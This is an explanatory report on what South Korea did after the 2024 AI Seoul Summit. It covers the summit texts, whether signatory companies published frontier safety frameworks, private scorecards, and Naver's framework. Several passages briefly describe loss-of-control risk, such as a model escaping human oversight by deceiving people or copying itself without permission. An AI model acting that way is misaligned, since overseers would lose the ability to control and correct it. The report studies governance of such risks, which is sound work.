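# What South Korea did with the outcomes of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit

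## What was agreed in Seoul in May 2024

The AI Seoul Summit was an international meeting on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series, after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Governments adopted three texts in Seoul, and sixteen AI companies signed a fourth. None of the four is legally binding. South Korea was involved in all four. Its president and its science minister co-chaired the government sessions, and two of the sixteen companies, the internet firm Naver and Samsung Electronics, have their headquarters in the country.

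### Between Bletchley Park and Paris

On the opening day of the Bletchley Park summit, Britain announced that the next two summits would be held in South Korea in six months and in France in a year, according to The Korea Times article *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). The Bletchley meeting produced a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union. It also led to two developments that shaped the Seoul agenda. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AI safety institutes (public bodies that study and test advanced models), and a panel of international experts took on a two-part report about the state of the science. The interim part came out at the start of the Seoul summit.

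South Korea at first expected a "mini virtual summit", held by teleconference as an interim review of what governments had done since the Bletchley summit. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which is responsible for AI policy, described this a week after Bletchley in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). Its delegation had told other governments in bilateral talks that Korea favoured minimal regulation to avoid holding back the industry. Its minister, Lee Jong-ho, also undertook to consider a framework for safety testing and research institutes for AI safety.

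By May 2024 the agenda had widened. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as the three priorities, with inclusivity meaning that everyone should share fairly in the benefits of AI. Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, presented this wider scope as the point of the meeting. Critics thought the new topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS agreed that the complaint had some merit. Attendance and press coverage both fell, which CSIS considered normal for a "mini summit".

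The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as co-chairs of the leaders' session, held by video on 21 May. On 22 May Lee and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, co-chaired the ministers' meeting in Seoul, which had one session on AI safety and another on sustainability and resilience. South Korea and the UK invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

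Korea also held its own event, the AI Global Forum, in Seoul on 22 May, in parallel with the ministers' meeting. The Asia Business Daily reported that the forum originated in a proposal Yoon had made at the United Nations the previous September. In *Opening Remarks*, Cho (2024), Korea's foreign minister, described it as a platform for governments, companies and others to discuss AI with equal access, and thanked the British as co-hosts of the summit. At the forum, fourteen companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a broader promise of responsible AI, which The Korea Times reported alongside the summit's company commitments in *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). The two company texts are easy to confuse because the forum and the summit shared a city, a date and most of their participants. Korea and the UK jointly backed the summit's commitments,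 while the pledge came from the Korean forum.

### Frontier AI, severe risk, risk threshold, safety framework

The companies that signed in Seoul defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models at a given time, a model that qualified in 2024 may be far behind two years later.

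The ministers in Seoul gave two examples of severe risk but no single-sentence definition. The first was a model that gives real help to someone trying to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model that escapes human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Specialists call this loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer influence or stop an AI system. Governments dealt with everyday faults, such as a wrong answer or a biased hiring tool, elsewhere in the texts.

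A risk threshold is the level at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the developer reduces it. A safety framework is a published document explaining how a company will measure and respond to such risks. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, dates the first of these frameworks to September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), frameworks usually cover tests for severe risks, information security, safeguards on the released product, and rules on who inside the company is responsible for this work.

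Suppose a company worries that its model could help someone make a nerve agent. Its framework might set the threshold at the point where the model gives a person with ordinary chemistry training substantial help that a library would not. The company tests the model before release. If the results come close to the threshold, it trains the model to refuse such requests, filters its answers, and guards its weights, the file of numbers a thief could use to run a copy. If further tests show that the risk is still above the threshold, the company does not release the model.

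### The leaders' declaration and its annex

On 21 May the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. The text, published by the UK government as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), has nine paragraphs, and most of its verbs express an attitude, such as "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "call for". The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. They wanted national AI rules to work together across borders, and they backed the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers.

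The fourth paragraph bears most on what Korea did afterwards. In it, the leaders support one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other institutions, "including supervisory bodies", and undertake to strive for cooperation among them. They write much less about the companies. They recognise that developers of frontier AI carry a particular responsibility and, "in this regard, note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". In diplomatic usage, noting a text means acknowledging it without adopting it. No paragraph sets a deadline. The leaders end by looking forward to the next meeting, in France.

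The same ten countries and the European Union attached an annex on the science of AI safety. The Korean presidential office put the English text on its own website, as the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The annex has more practical content than the declaration. The signatories list steps that they may take together:

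- sharing information about what models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging tests and data sets, or building them jointly
- setting up shared technical resources

They also intended to coordinate their work and report progress, but did not specify to whom or how often. The closing paragraph contains a "shared ambition to develop an international network" among key partners. The UK government's press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, described a stronger commitment, and it went further than the text elsewhere too.

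Korea's firmer commitment came from Yoon, who announced in his opening remarks that the country planned to launch its own AI Safety Institute as part of the global network. He gave no date, but the institute opened that November. The United States took the first step towards the network itself when its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans on the summit's first day for the institutes to meet in San Francisco later in 2024, as Ramage (2024) recounts in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* for the Korea Economic Institute of America.

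### The ministers' statement on severe risks

The next day, ministers of 27 countries and the representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The signatories were all the governments behind the declaration, plus India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and eleven others. China took part in the discussion but is not listed as a signatory, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

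Of the government texts, the ministerial statement has the most substance on severe risks, and it contains two plans that can be checked against later events. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without proper safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They did so "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, about nine months later. Here too the British press release is stronger than what the ministers signed. In the release, countries agree for the first time to develop shared thresholds, but in the statement they only plan to collaborate on identifying them and hope to have proposals ready. A government that brought no proposals to Paris would be hard to fault, because the statement expressed only an ambition.

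In the other undertaking, the ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI "in our respective jurisdictions". They also recognised an increasing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of models developed there that could pose severe risks. For Korea, that means Korean developers. The ministers set no date for either task and did not say whether a framework has to be a law.

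The ministers were a little more specific about cooperation than the leaders had been. They planned to share best practices and test data, as appropriate, through their safety institutes or similar bodies, and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They also said that testing methods must take account of different languages and cultures, which matters to South Korea because its companies build models for Korean speakers.

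The rest of the statement covers innovation and inclusivity, with passages on better access to AI resources for small firms and universities, AI education, help for developing countries and lower energy use. The ministers' encouragement of low-power AI chips looks like a Korean contribution, since Lee had already promoted them at Bletchley Park and mentioned them again in his closing comment in Seoul. In the same comment, he promised to carry the results of the British and Korean summits forward to France. In the same press release, Donelan said the UK would continue to play "the leading role on the global stage" in these conversations. The co-hosts did not publish any division of the follow-up work between them.

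### What the sixteen companies promised

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the summit. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and the two Korean firms. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) credits both governments with securing the commitments. In that release, Lee welcomed the commitments and said he expected companies to put effective safety measures in place over the whole life of a model. He also hoped that they would later build networks with the "AI Safety Institute".

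The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain only one duty with a deadline, which comes early in the text. Each company had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, under three headings that the companies called outcomes. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

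Outcome 1, that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively, takes up five of the eight paragraphs. Companies commit to assessing their frontier models over the models' whole life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also commit to setting risk thresholds, explaining how they arrived at them, giving examples of situations they would regard as intolerable, and monitoring how close a model is to a threshold. They agree to describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below the thresholds and the procedure they will follow if a model reaches one. In the strongest sentence in any of the Seoul texts, the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The fifth paragraph commits them to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

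Outcome 2 concerns accountability within the company, where someone must have the responsibility, role and resources to carry out the commitments. Outcome 3 concerns transparency. Companies must report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the details they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home government or a body it appoints, as appropriate.

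The companies also affirmed a list of current good practices, without setting dates for them. These include having internal and external testers attack their models (red-teaming), protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and giving users ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

The strength of the promise not to develop or deploy a model depends on the risk thresholds, which each company sets for itself. Thresholds "should" have input from trusted actors such as the home government, as appropriate. As a safeguard against vagueness, the companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. They may change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change publicly. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, and no one was assigned to decide which models qualify. A company could in principle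 sign and later claim that none of its models is advanced enough to be covered. This matters more for companies some way behind the leaders than for OpenAI or Google.

The signatories defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. The South Korean government is therefore the home government for Naver and Samsung, but not for the other fourteen companies. The commitments allow, but do not require, a home government to evaluate a company's models, advise on its thresholds and receive information it does not publish.

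### Who would check

None of the four documents names a body to check whether anyone keeps these promises. The companies came closest in their last paragraph, where they agreed to explain "how, if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in judging whether a company adheres to its framework, so a company could comply by stating that they take no part. The leaders intended to report progress on safety science but did not specify to whom, and the ministers named no one to collect the proposals on thresholds.

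Several people the British government quoted in support of the commitments regarded them as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, wrote that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary promise. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

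There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep their promises unprompted. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four large developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico found in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access. The magazine asked the British technology ministry about this and when it would push for mandatory rules. The ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

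The British government handled what administration there was. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), notes that the three government texts first appeared on the British government's website. The same website hosts the official page for the company commitments, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which lists the signatories. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government updated the page and the list grew from sixteen to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai. The page does not record which signatories have published a framework.

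### The promises and their deadlines

Seven promises fell, wholly or partly, to the Korean government or to the two Korean companies. Only two of them had a date.

| Promise | Who has to act | Deadline | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework for severe risks | Signatory companies, in Korea Naver and Samsung | Before the summit in France (February 2025) | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
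| Set risk thresholds, and neither develop nor deploy a frontier model whose risks stay above them | The same companies | None | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Share with the home government, as appropriate, what the company cannot publish | The same companies, with the Korean government as recipient | None | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Support safety institutes, link them in a network and share testing methods | Signatory governments, including Korea | None | Seoul Declaration, Seoul Statement of Intent, Seoul Ministerial Statement |
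| Launch a Korean AI Safety Institute | Korean government | None | Opening remarks by Yoon |
| Establish a national framework for the risks of frontier AI, and promote outside evaluation of models developed at home | 27 countries and the EU, including Korea | None | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, including Korea | Before the summit in France (an "ambition") | Seoul Ministerial Statement |

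## Who checked whether the companies kept their commitments

Private groups did nearly all the published checking of whether companies kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British government kept the list of signatories. Three non-profits (METR, the Midas Project and SaferAI) compared what the companies had published with what they had promised. Searches in Korean and English found no such comparison by a Korean public body.

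There is more evidence on whether companies published safety frameworks than on whether those frameworks are any good, and the least on whether companies do what they wrote.

### Who published a framework

The British government's page on the commitments shows who signed, but not who delivered. The nearest thing to an official tally is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index on the American testing group's website. The method is simple. METR links to each company's document, names the signatories that have none, and awards no grades. It also warns readers not to take a listing as an endorsement. This is how the twenty signatories stood in December 2025:

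| Signatory | Headquarters | Document in METR's index |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| Anthropic | United States | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google | United States | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Magic | United States | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Meta | United States | Frontier AI Framework |
| Microsoft | United States | Frontier Governance Framework |
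| Nvidia | United States | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| OpenAI | United States | Preparedness Framework |
| xAI | United States | Risk Management Framework |
| Cohere | Canada | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework |
| IBM | United States | Listed apart: a summary of existing practices |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Listed apart: an on-device AI safety framework |
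| Inflection AI | United States | None |
| Mistral AI | France | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None |
| 01.ai | China | None |
| MiniMax | China | None |
| Zhipu.ai | China | None |

Twelve of the twenty companies had a framework and six had nothing. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group. IBM had described its existing governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers on-device AI. The number of defaulters is six or eight, depending on whether these two are included. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) includes both and counts eight.

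Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, but only three of the nine companies based elsewhere had done so, including Naver. None of the three Chinese signatories had. However, Zhang and colleagues describe a separate set of domestic safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, in which they promised to assess and test their models.

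The February 2025 deadline seems to have worked, but only briefly. An earlier version of METR's index listed eleven companies with a framework and seven without. By March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris summit, METR counted twelve, with Nvidia added. It still counted twelve in December, so in nine months none of the remaining companies had produced a framework that METR would list.

The evidence for 2026 is less complete. The paper by Zhang and colleagues came out in June, but its figure of eight comes from METR's index, and no newer full count has turned up. If Mistral or Zhipu published a framework later in 2026, the tally above would miss it. There is better evidence on existing frameworks, which companies were changing quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later.

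### What the frameworks contain

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card on the original sixteen companies. Ten had not publicly fulfilled the promise in full. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both released documents, so the group did not think that releasing one was enough. Its main complaint about the companies that had published something, including OpenAI and Microsoft, was that their risk thresholds were vague and left too much out.

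The group credited several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing the serious dangers that worry specialists, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. The grades are one small organisation's opinion, based on the documents and any evidence it had of the companies' conduct. They are most useful as a record of how things stood at the deadline.

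SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, went into much more detail. It scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

- identifying risks
- analysing and evaluating them
- treating them, for instance with safeguards or better security
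- governing the whole process inside the company

Researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if the company did not mention the matter, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. A bare acknowledgement received 10%. Firm language such as "will" scored higher than optional language such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and a colleague scored governance, then two more people reviewed all the scores for consistency.

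Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the lowest scores were Naver's 10% and Cohere's 8%. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and combined best practice reached 75%. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed.

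These percentages need some care. SaferAI deliberately measured a young industry against an ideal that older industries took decades to approach. It also scored documents, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its document. Reviewers also disagree. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google 20%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

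A simpler test of the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high is to check what the companies' frameworks contain. METR did this for the twelve frameworks in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Combining METR's lists shows that only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, contain all three elements. That is six of the twenty signatories, and the count is generous because METR noted only whether an element was there. Meta, for example, promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote in its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether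 other companies adopted similar ones.

In 2026 several of these companies weakened their written commitments. Anthropic revised its policy in February and, as Zhang and colleagues recount, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It argued that one company pausing alone would not solve a collective problem. In July the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), an article in the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned the red lines at which they had said they would stop development. These were four of the six companies with the most complete frameworks. Anthropic still had the highest overall grade, a C+. Mistral, graded for the first time, came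 last with an F.

Anthropic explained its change publicly, as the Seoul text requires. The revision could still be read either as breaking the promise not to develop a model in the extreme case or as a permitted update, and the governments that obtained the commitments never appointed anyone to decide which it is.

### Whether the companies do what they wrote

On the day of the signing, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that the promise was more real than almost any other kind a company could make. He complained that people paid almost no attention to what such documents said or whether companies followed them, and he hoped this would change.

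Several readers now examine the companies' documents closely, but the companies' conduct is much harder to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difficulty to a gap in information. The staff who carry out a framework know whether the company is following it, but governments, customers and rival firms don't, and often neither do the company's own board and most of its employees.

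Outsiders can sometimes catch a lapse from public evidence. SaferAI noted that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the document in which a developer reports test results), although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing such results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed about their behaviour. Their study shows that a small academic team can do a fair amount of checking without inside access. OpenAI came top with 83%, which can't be compared with SaferAI's 33% for the same company because the promises and the criteria differ.

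Where public evidence is insufficient, Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent reviewer assess from inside the company whether it follows its own framework. The reviewer would not judge whether the framework is strict enough. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission compliance reviews of this kind.

In the cheapest review, a large accounting firm would read the framework and some basic documents, and the company would only acknowledge that a review had taken place. In the most thorough, reviewers would examine internal systems every year, publish a summary, and expect the company to delay some releases until it had fixed key failings. Reviews take money and staff time, and they give people access to information they could misuse. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach customer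 data at the bank Capital One.

Part of this oversight has had a legal basis in the United States since 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A similar law in New York takes effect a year later. Six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have also signed a newer voluntary text at the White House. *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*, an article by 유 (2026) for the Korean news site Newsway, describes this as a move from internal checks to outside audits and board supervision.

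### The search for a Korean check

Any Korean assessment of whether the companies kept their commitments would most likely appear in press releases from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), publications by Korea AISI (the safety institute that opened in November 2024), or records of the National Assembly's annual audit, in which lawmakers question ministries about their work. Research institutes and civic groups might also have examined the question.

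Searches in Korean and English found no official report on whether the signatories had complied. Searches of the Korean web also found no check by the ministry and no questions about compliance in the Assembly's audit. Korean news searches found articles about foreign scorecards, such as one in Seoul Shinmun.

Nobody went through the websites of Korea AISI, individual research institutes and civic groups one by one, and a Korean academic could easily have written a paper or briefing that a general search does not reach. The ministry may also have asked Naver and Samsung about their frameworks in private, so it is only a guess that no one in the Korean government ever checked. It is fairly safe to conclude that Korea published no official scorecard like the Midas Project's, because Korean newspapers reported an American institute's grades company by company and would very probably have reported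 a Korean government's verdict on OpenAI or Samsung.

The National AI Strategy Committee and MSIT produced the government's AI plan for 2026 to 2028, published as 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Its stated vision is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve strategic areas include computing infrastructure, talent, AI models, regulatory reform, defence and a global AI initiative. AI safety is not in any of their titles, although the chapters on the global initiative or regulatory reform could still cover it.

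In October 2026, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, a report for the newspaper Electronic Times, described Korea AISI as building a national system for evaluating the safety of AI. Testing AI systems is arguably more valuable than reading company policies, but it does not show the public whether a signatory published its framework or kept to it.

The ministry has also dealt directly with at least one foreign signatory. It signed an agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and cybersecurity on 18 June 2026, according to OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties* (2026), a brief online report. Anthropic now has an office in Seoul and large Korean customers. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* mentions that Naver's engineers use its coding tool and that Samsung Electronics is adopting its Claude models.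 The agreement came four months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It covers cooperation and is not a compliance check, but it gave Korean officials an occasion to ask about the change, though it is not public whether they did.

### How much a co-host owed

The Midas Project describes the commitments as promises to the British and South Korean governments as well as to the public, which is one reason to argue that South Korea should have checked whether the companies kept them. Both governments also took credit for securing the commitments. Jimmy Pham, a program manager at the group, argued that governments and civil society have a critical role in making sure that companies do not benefit from the reputation a promise brings and then fail to follow through.

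Checking whether twenty companies have published a document also takes few resources, and it requires no legal powers or confidential information. A small watchdog group did it, and assigned grades, within days of the deadline.

Another drawback of relying on private monitors is that some have ties to the companies they monitor. METR offers to help companies develop safety policies, and SaferAI worked on one of the frameworks it later scored. Both are open about this, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few specialists, but a public body without such ties would still have been a useful addition. Home governments also have an advantage over non-profits, because the commitments encourage companies to share details with them that are withheld from the public.

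None of the Seoul texts gave Korea the task of checking the commitments, and the companies did not have to let any government help judge their compliance. Eighteen of the twenty signatories have their headquarters outside Korea, and Korean officials had no authority over them. A company worried about leaks would also have had good reason to keep a foreign government's reviewers away from its internal records. Britain had the same standing as co-host, and its page for the commitments went no further than a list of names. The deadline also fell at a summit hosted by France.

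Korea also has limited influence over the leading developers, and some Korean observers think it is shrinking. In the ZDNet Korea article *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*, 김 (2026) reports that discussion of AI safety is narrowing to the countries and companies that own frontier models. These companies also increasingly shape evaluation methods and safety standards. California can require a large developer to follow its framework and can fine it, while Korea, as a former summit host, could at most have embarrassed a developer.

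These objections are strong for the foreign companies, at least against anything beyond a public list of who had delivered. Korea had no duty to audit OpenAI and no realistic means of doing so. But most of the objections don't apply to Naver and Samsung. Both are Korean companies, and in the ministerial statement Korea had accepted a role in promoting outside evaluation of models developed at home. METR also handled the two differently in its index, listing a framework for one and setting the other's document apart. A Korean official could have begun checking whether both had kept the promise by reading those two documents.

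## Naver's safety framework, from 2024 to 2026

Of the two Korean documents, METR counted only Naver's as a safety framework. Naver (2024) dated its AI Safety Framework 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the companies signed in Seoul and almost eight months before their deadline. The 2024 text deals with how capable AI models are and what people might do with them, while version 2.0, issued in July 2026, deals with the services that run on the models, such as search and shopping. Version 2.0 does not mention loss of control, one of the two main risks in the 2024 text.

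Naver began working on AI safety before the summit. It published AI principles in 2021 and added an internal ethics consultation, known as CHEC, in 2022. In January 2024 it set up a Future AI Center, with about 100 staff, directly under the chief executive, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Naver released its safety framework in June, and the same newspaper's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

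### The 2024 version

Naver identified two risks, loss of control and misuse. It drew up a scale to determine when to evaluate a model for loss of control, and a matrix to determine whether to release a model given the risk of misuse.

The English text of Naver (2024) presents loss of control as a danger the company itself takes seriously, while the Korean original presents it as something other people worry about. The English text defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and in it Naver promises to keep looking for signs of alarm. In the Korean text, the risk is that people will be unable to influence AI systems at some future point. Naver adds there that this risk does not grow steadily as performance improves, but that some people think it could arise once systems become advanced enough, and that society's concern is a reason to keep watch.

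The scale has three levels. Hyperscale AI means very large systems in general, and Naver set no evaluation cycle for it. Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist now or will exist soon, and Naver aimed to evaluate these every three months, or earlier if their capability had risen sixfold. Future AI means systems that do not exist yet, and Naver postponed deciding on a cycle for them. In both languages, Naver presented the three-month cycle as an intention rather than a firm duty. It did not explain what an evaluation consists of or what result would make it stop. It also did not place its own HyperCLOVA X language models on the scale, so a reader cannot tell whether the three-month cycle ever applied to them.

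The misuse matrix is more concrete, because each of its four cells ends in a decision about release:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until additional safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Give access only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The English text gives turning biochemical material into weapons as its example of a special purpose, which is confusing because nobody would authorise users for that. The Korean text's example is developing biochemical substances, which has legitimate uses. Naver could therefore release a model for a licensed laboratory to qualified researchers only, and would withhold it entirely if it also needed strong safeguards. Naver thought this last case might exist "in theory". In its press release, Naver put the rule more softly, saying it would withhold any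 system needing extensive safeguards until it had reduced the risk.

The safety work that Naver described in the framework mostly dealt with risks other than a model helping to make a weapon or escaping human control. Naver had built Korean data sets on social bias and sensitive topics and used them on HyperCLOVA X. In April 2024 it joined government agencies and other AI companies in a public exercise in which participants tried to make language models produce harmful answers. The exercise covered seven topics, including cyberattacks, discrimination and false information. These tests are useful for a Korean search company, but they provide little evidence about the weapon and control risks.

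Naver also wanted the framework to help its business abroad. It was promoting "sovereign AI", meaning models that countries build around their own language and culture. It planned to develop such models with foreign partners and identify the risks specific to each culture. In December 2024 it presented its safety policies, including the framework, at the United Nations, according to the newspaper article *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN*.

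### A worked example of the sixfold rule

Naver allowed the computing power used in training to serve as a proxy for capability, because larger models are usually more capable. This computing power is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. In the framework, Naver gave no FLOP figures for its own models, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose Naver evaluates a frontier model on 1 January, and that training it took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next evaluation is due on 1 April. An earlier one becomes necessary if a new model reaches six times the old figure:

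6 × (2 × 10²⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In February Naver finishes a successor that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4.5 times the old figure, so the evaluation can wait until April. If the successor had taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 7.5 times the old figure, Naver would have had to evaluate it at once. In the Korean table the rule applies each time capability rises sixfold, so that larger model would presumably have become the new baseline, and the next early evaluation would have come at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

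The three-month cycle would trigger most evaluations. If a company's training compute grew smoothly by a factor of ten a year, it would take a little over nine months to grow sixfold, and three scheduled evaluations would have taken place by then. The sixfold rule would trigger an extra evaluation only when compute jumps suddenly, which does happen, because companies train models one at a time and a new one can be far larger than the last.

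Compute is also an imperfect stand-in for capability. A developer can make a model much better with a modest amount of further training or by connecting it to tools, and neither would come near a sixfold rise in compute. Measuring capability directly has a different problem, because a model that already answers 20% of a test's questions correctly can improve at most fivefold, which would never trigger the rule. Naver did not specify which tasks it had in mind.

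### Why SaferAI gave it 10%

SaferAI's study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Naver's 2024 framework 7% for identifying risks, 7% for analysing them, 8% for treating them and 18% for governance. Naver's overall score of 10% is the average of these four marks.

Naver scored 90% on two of the 65 criteria. One was how often it would evaluate its models, on which only Anthropic scored higher and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The other was giving the final decision on AI risks to its board or the board's risk management committee, on which Naver tied with OpenAI for the highest score. These two marks account for much of Naver's total. Under SaferAI's weights, the board criterion makes up about half of its governance score, and the evaluation schedule makes up more than half of its score for treating risks.

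Most of the other marks are zero or close to it, for reasons that Stelling and colleagues set out criterion by criterion:

- Naver covered loss of control and biochemical misuse but left out nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and automated AI research, without explaining why.
- It gave no indicator that would show loss of control getting closer, and for misuse only a vague one.
- It described no measures to protect its models from theft.
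- It promised to withhold deployment, but gave no point at which it would halt development.
- It did not commit to publishing evaluation results or notifying the government, and no outsider would review or repeat its tests.

Because of the last point, the framework scored 0% for transparency of results. Stelling and colleagues also found no internal audit, no procedure for incidents and no protection for employees who report problems.

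The 90% for board oversight looks generous, because it rests on a single line in a list and SaferAI's scale reserves that mark for comprehensive detail. Naver's zero for searching for unknown risks looks severe, since it had described a public red-teaming exercise, but the criterion asked for a process before release that looks for new kinds of danger. Still, the text supports the general finding well. Naver was precise about when it would test a model but vague about what it would test for and what would follow from the result.

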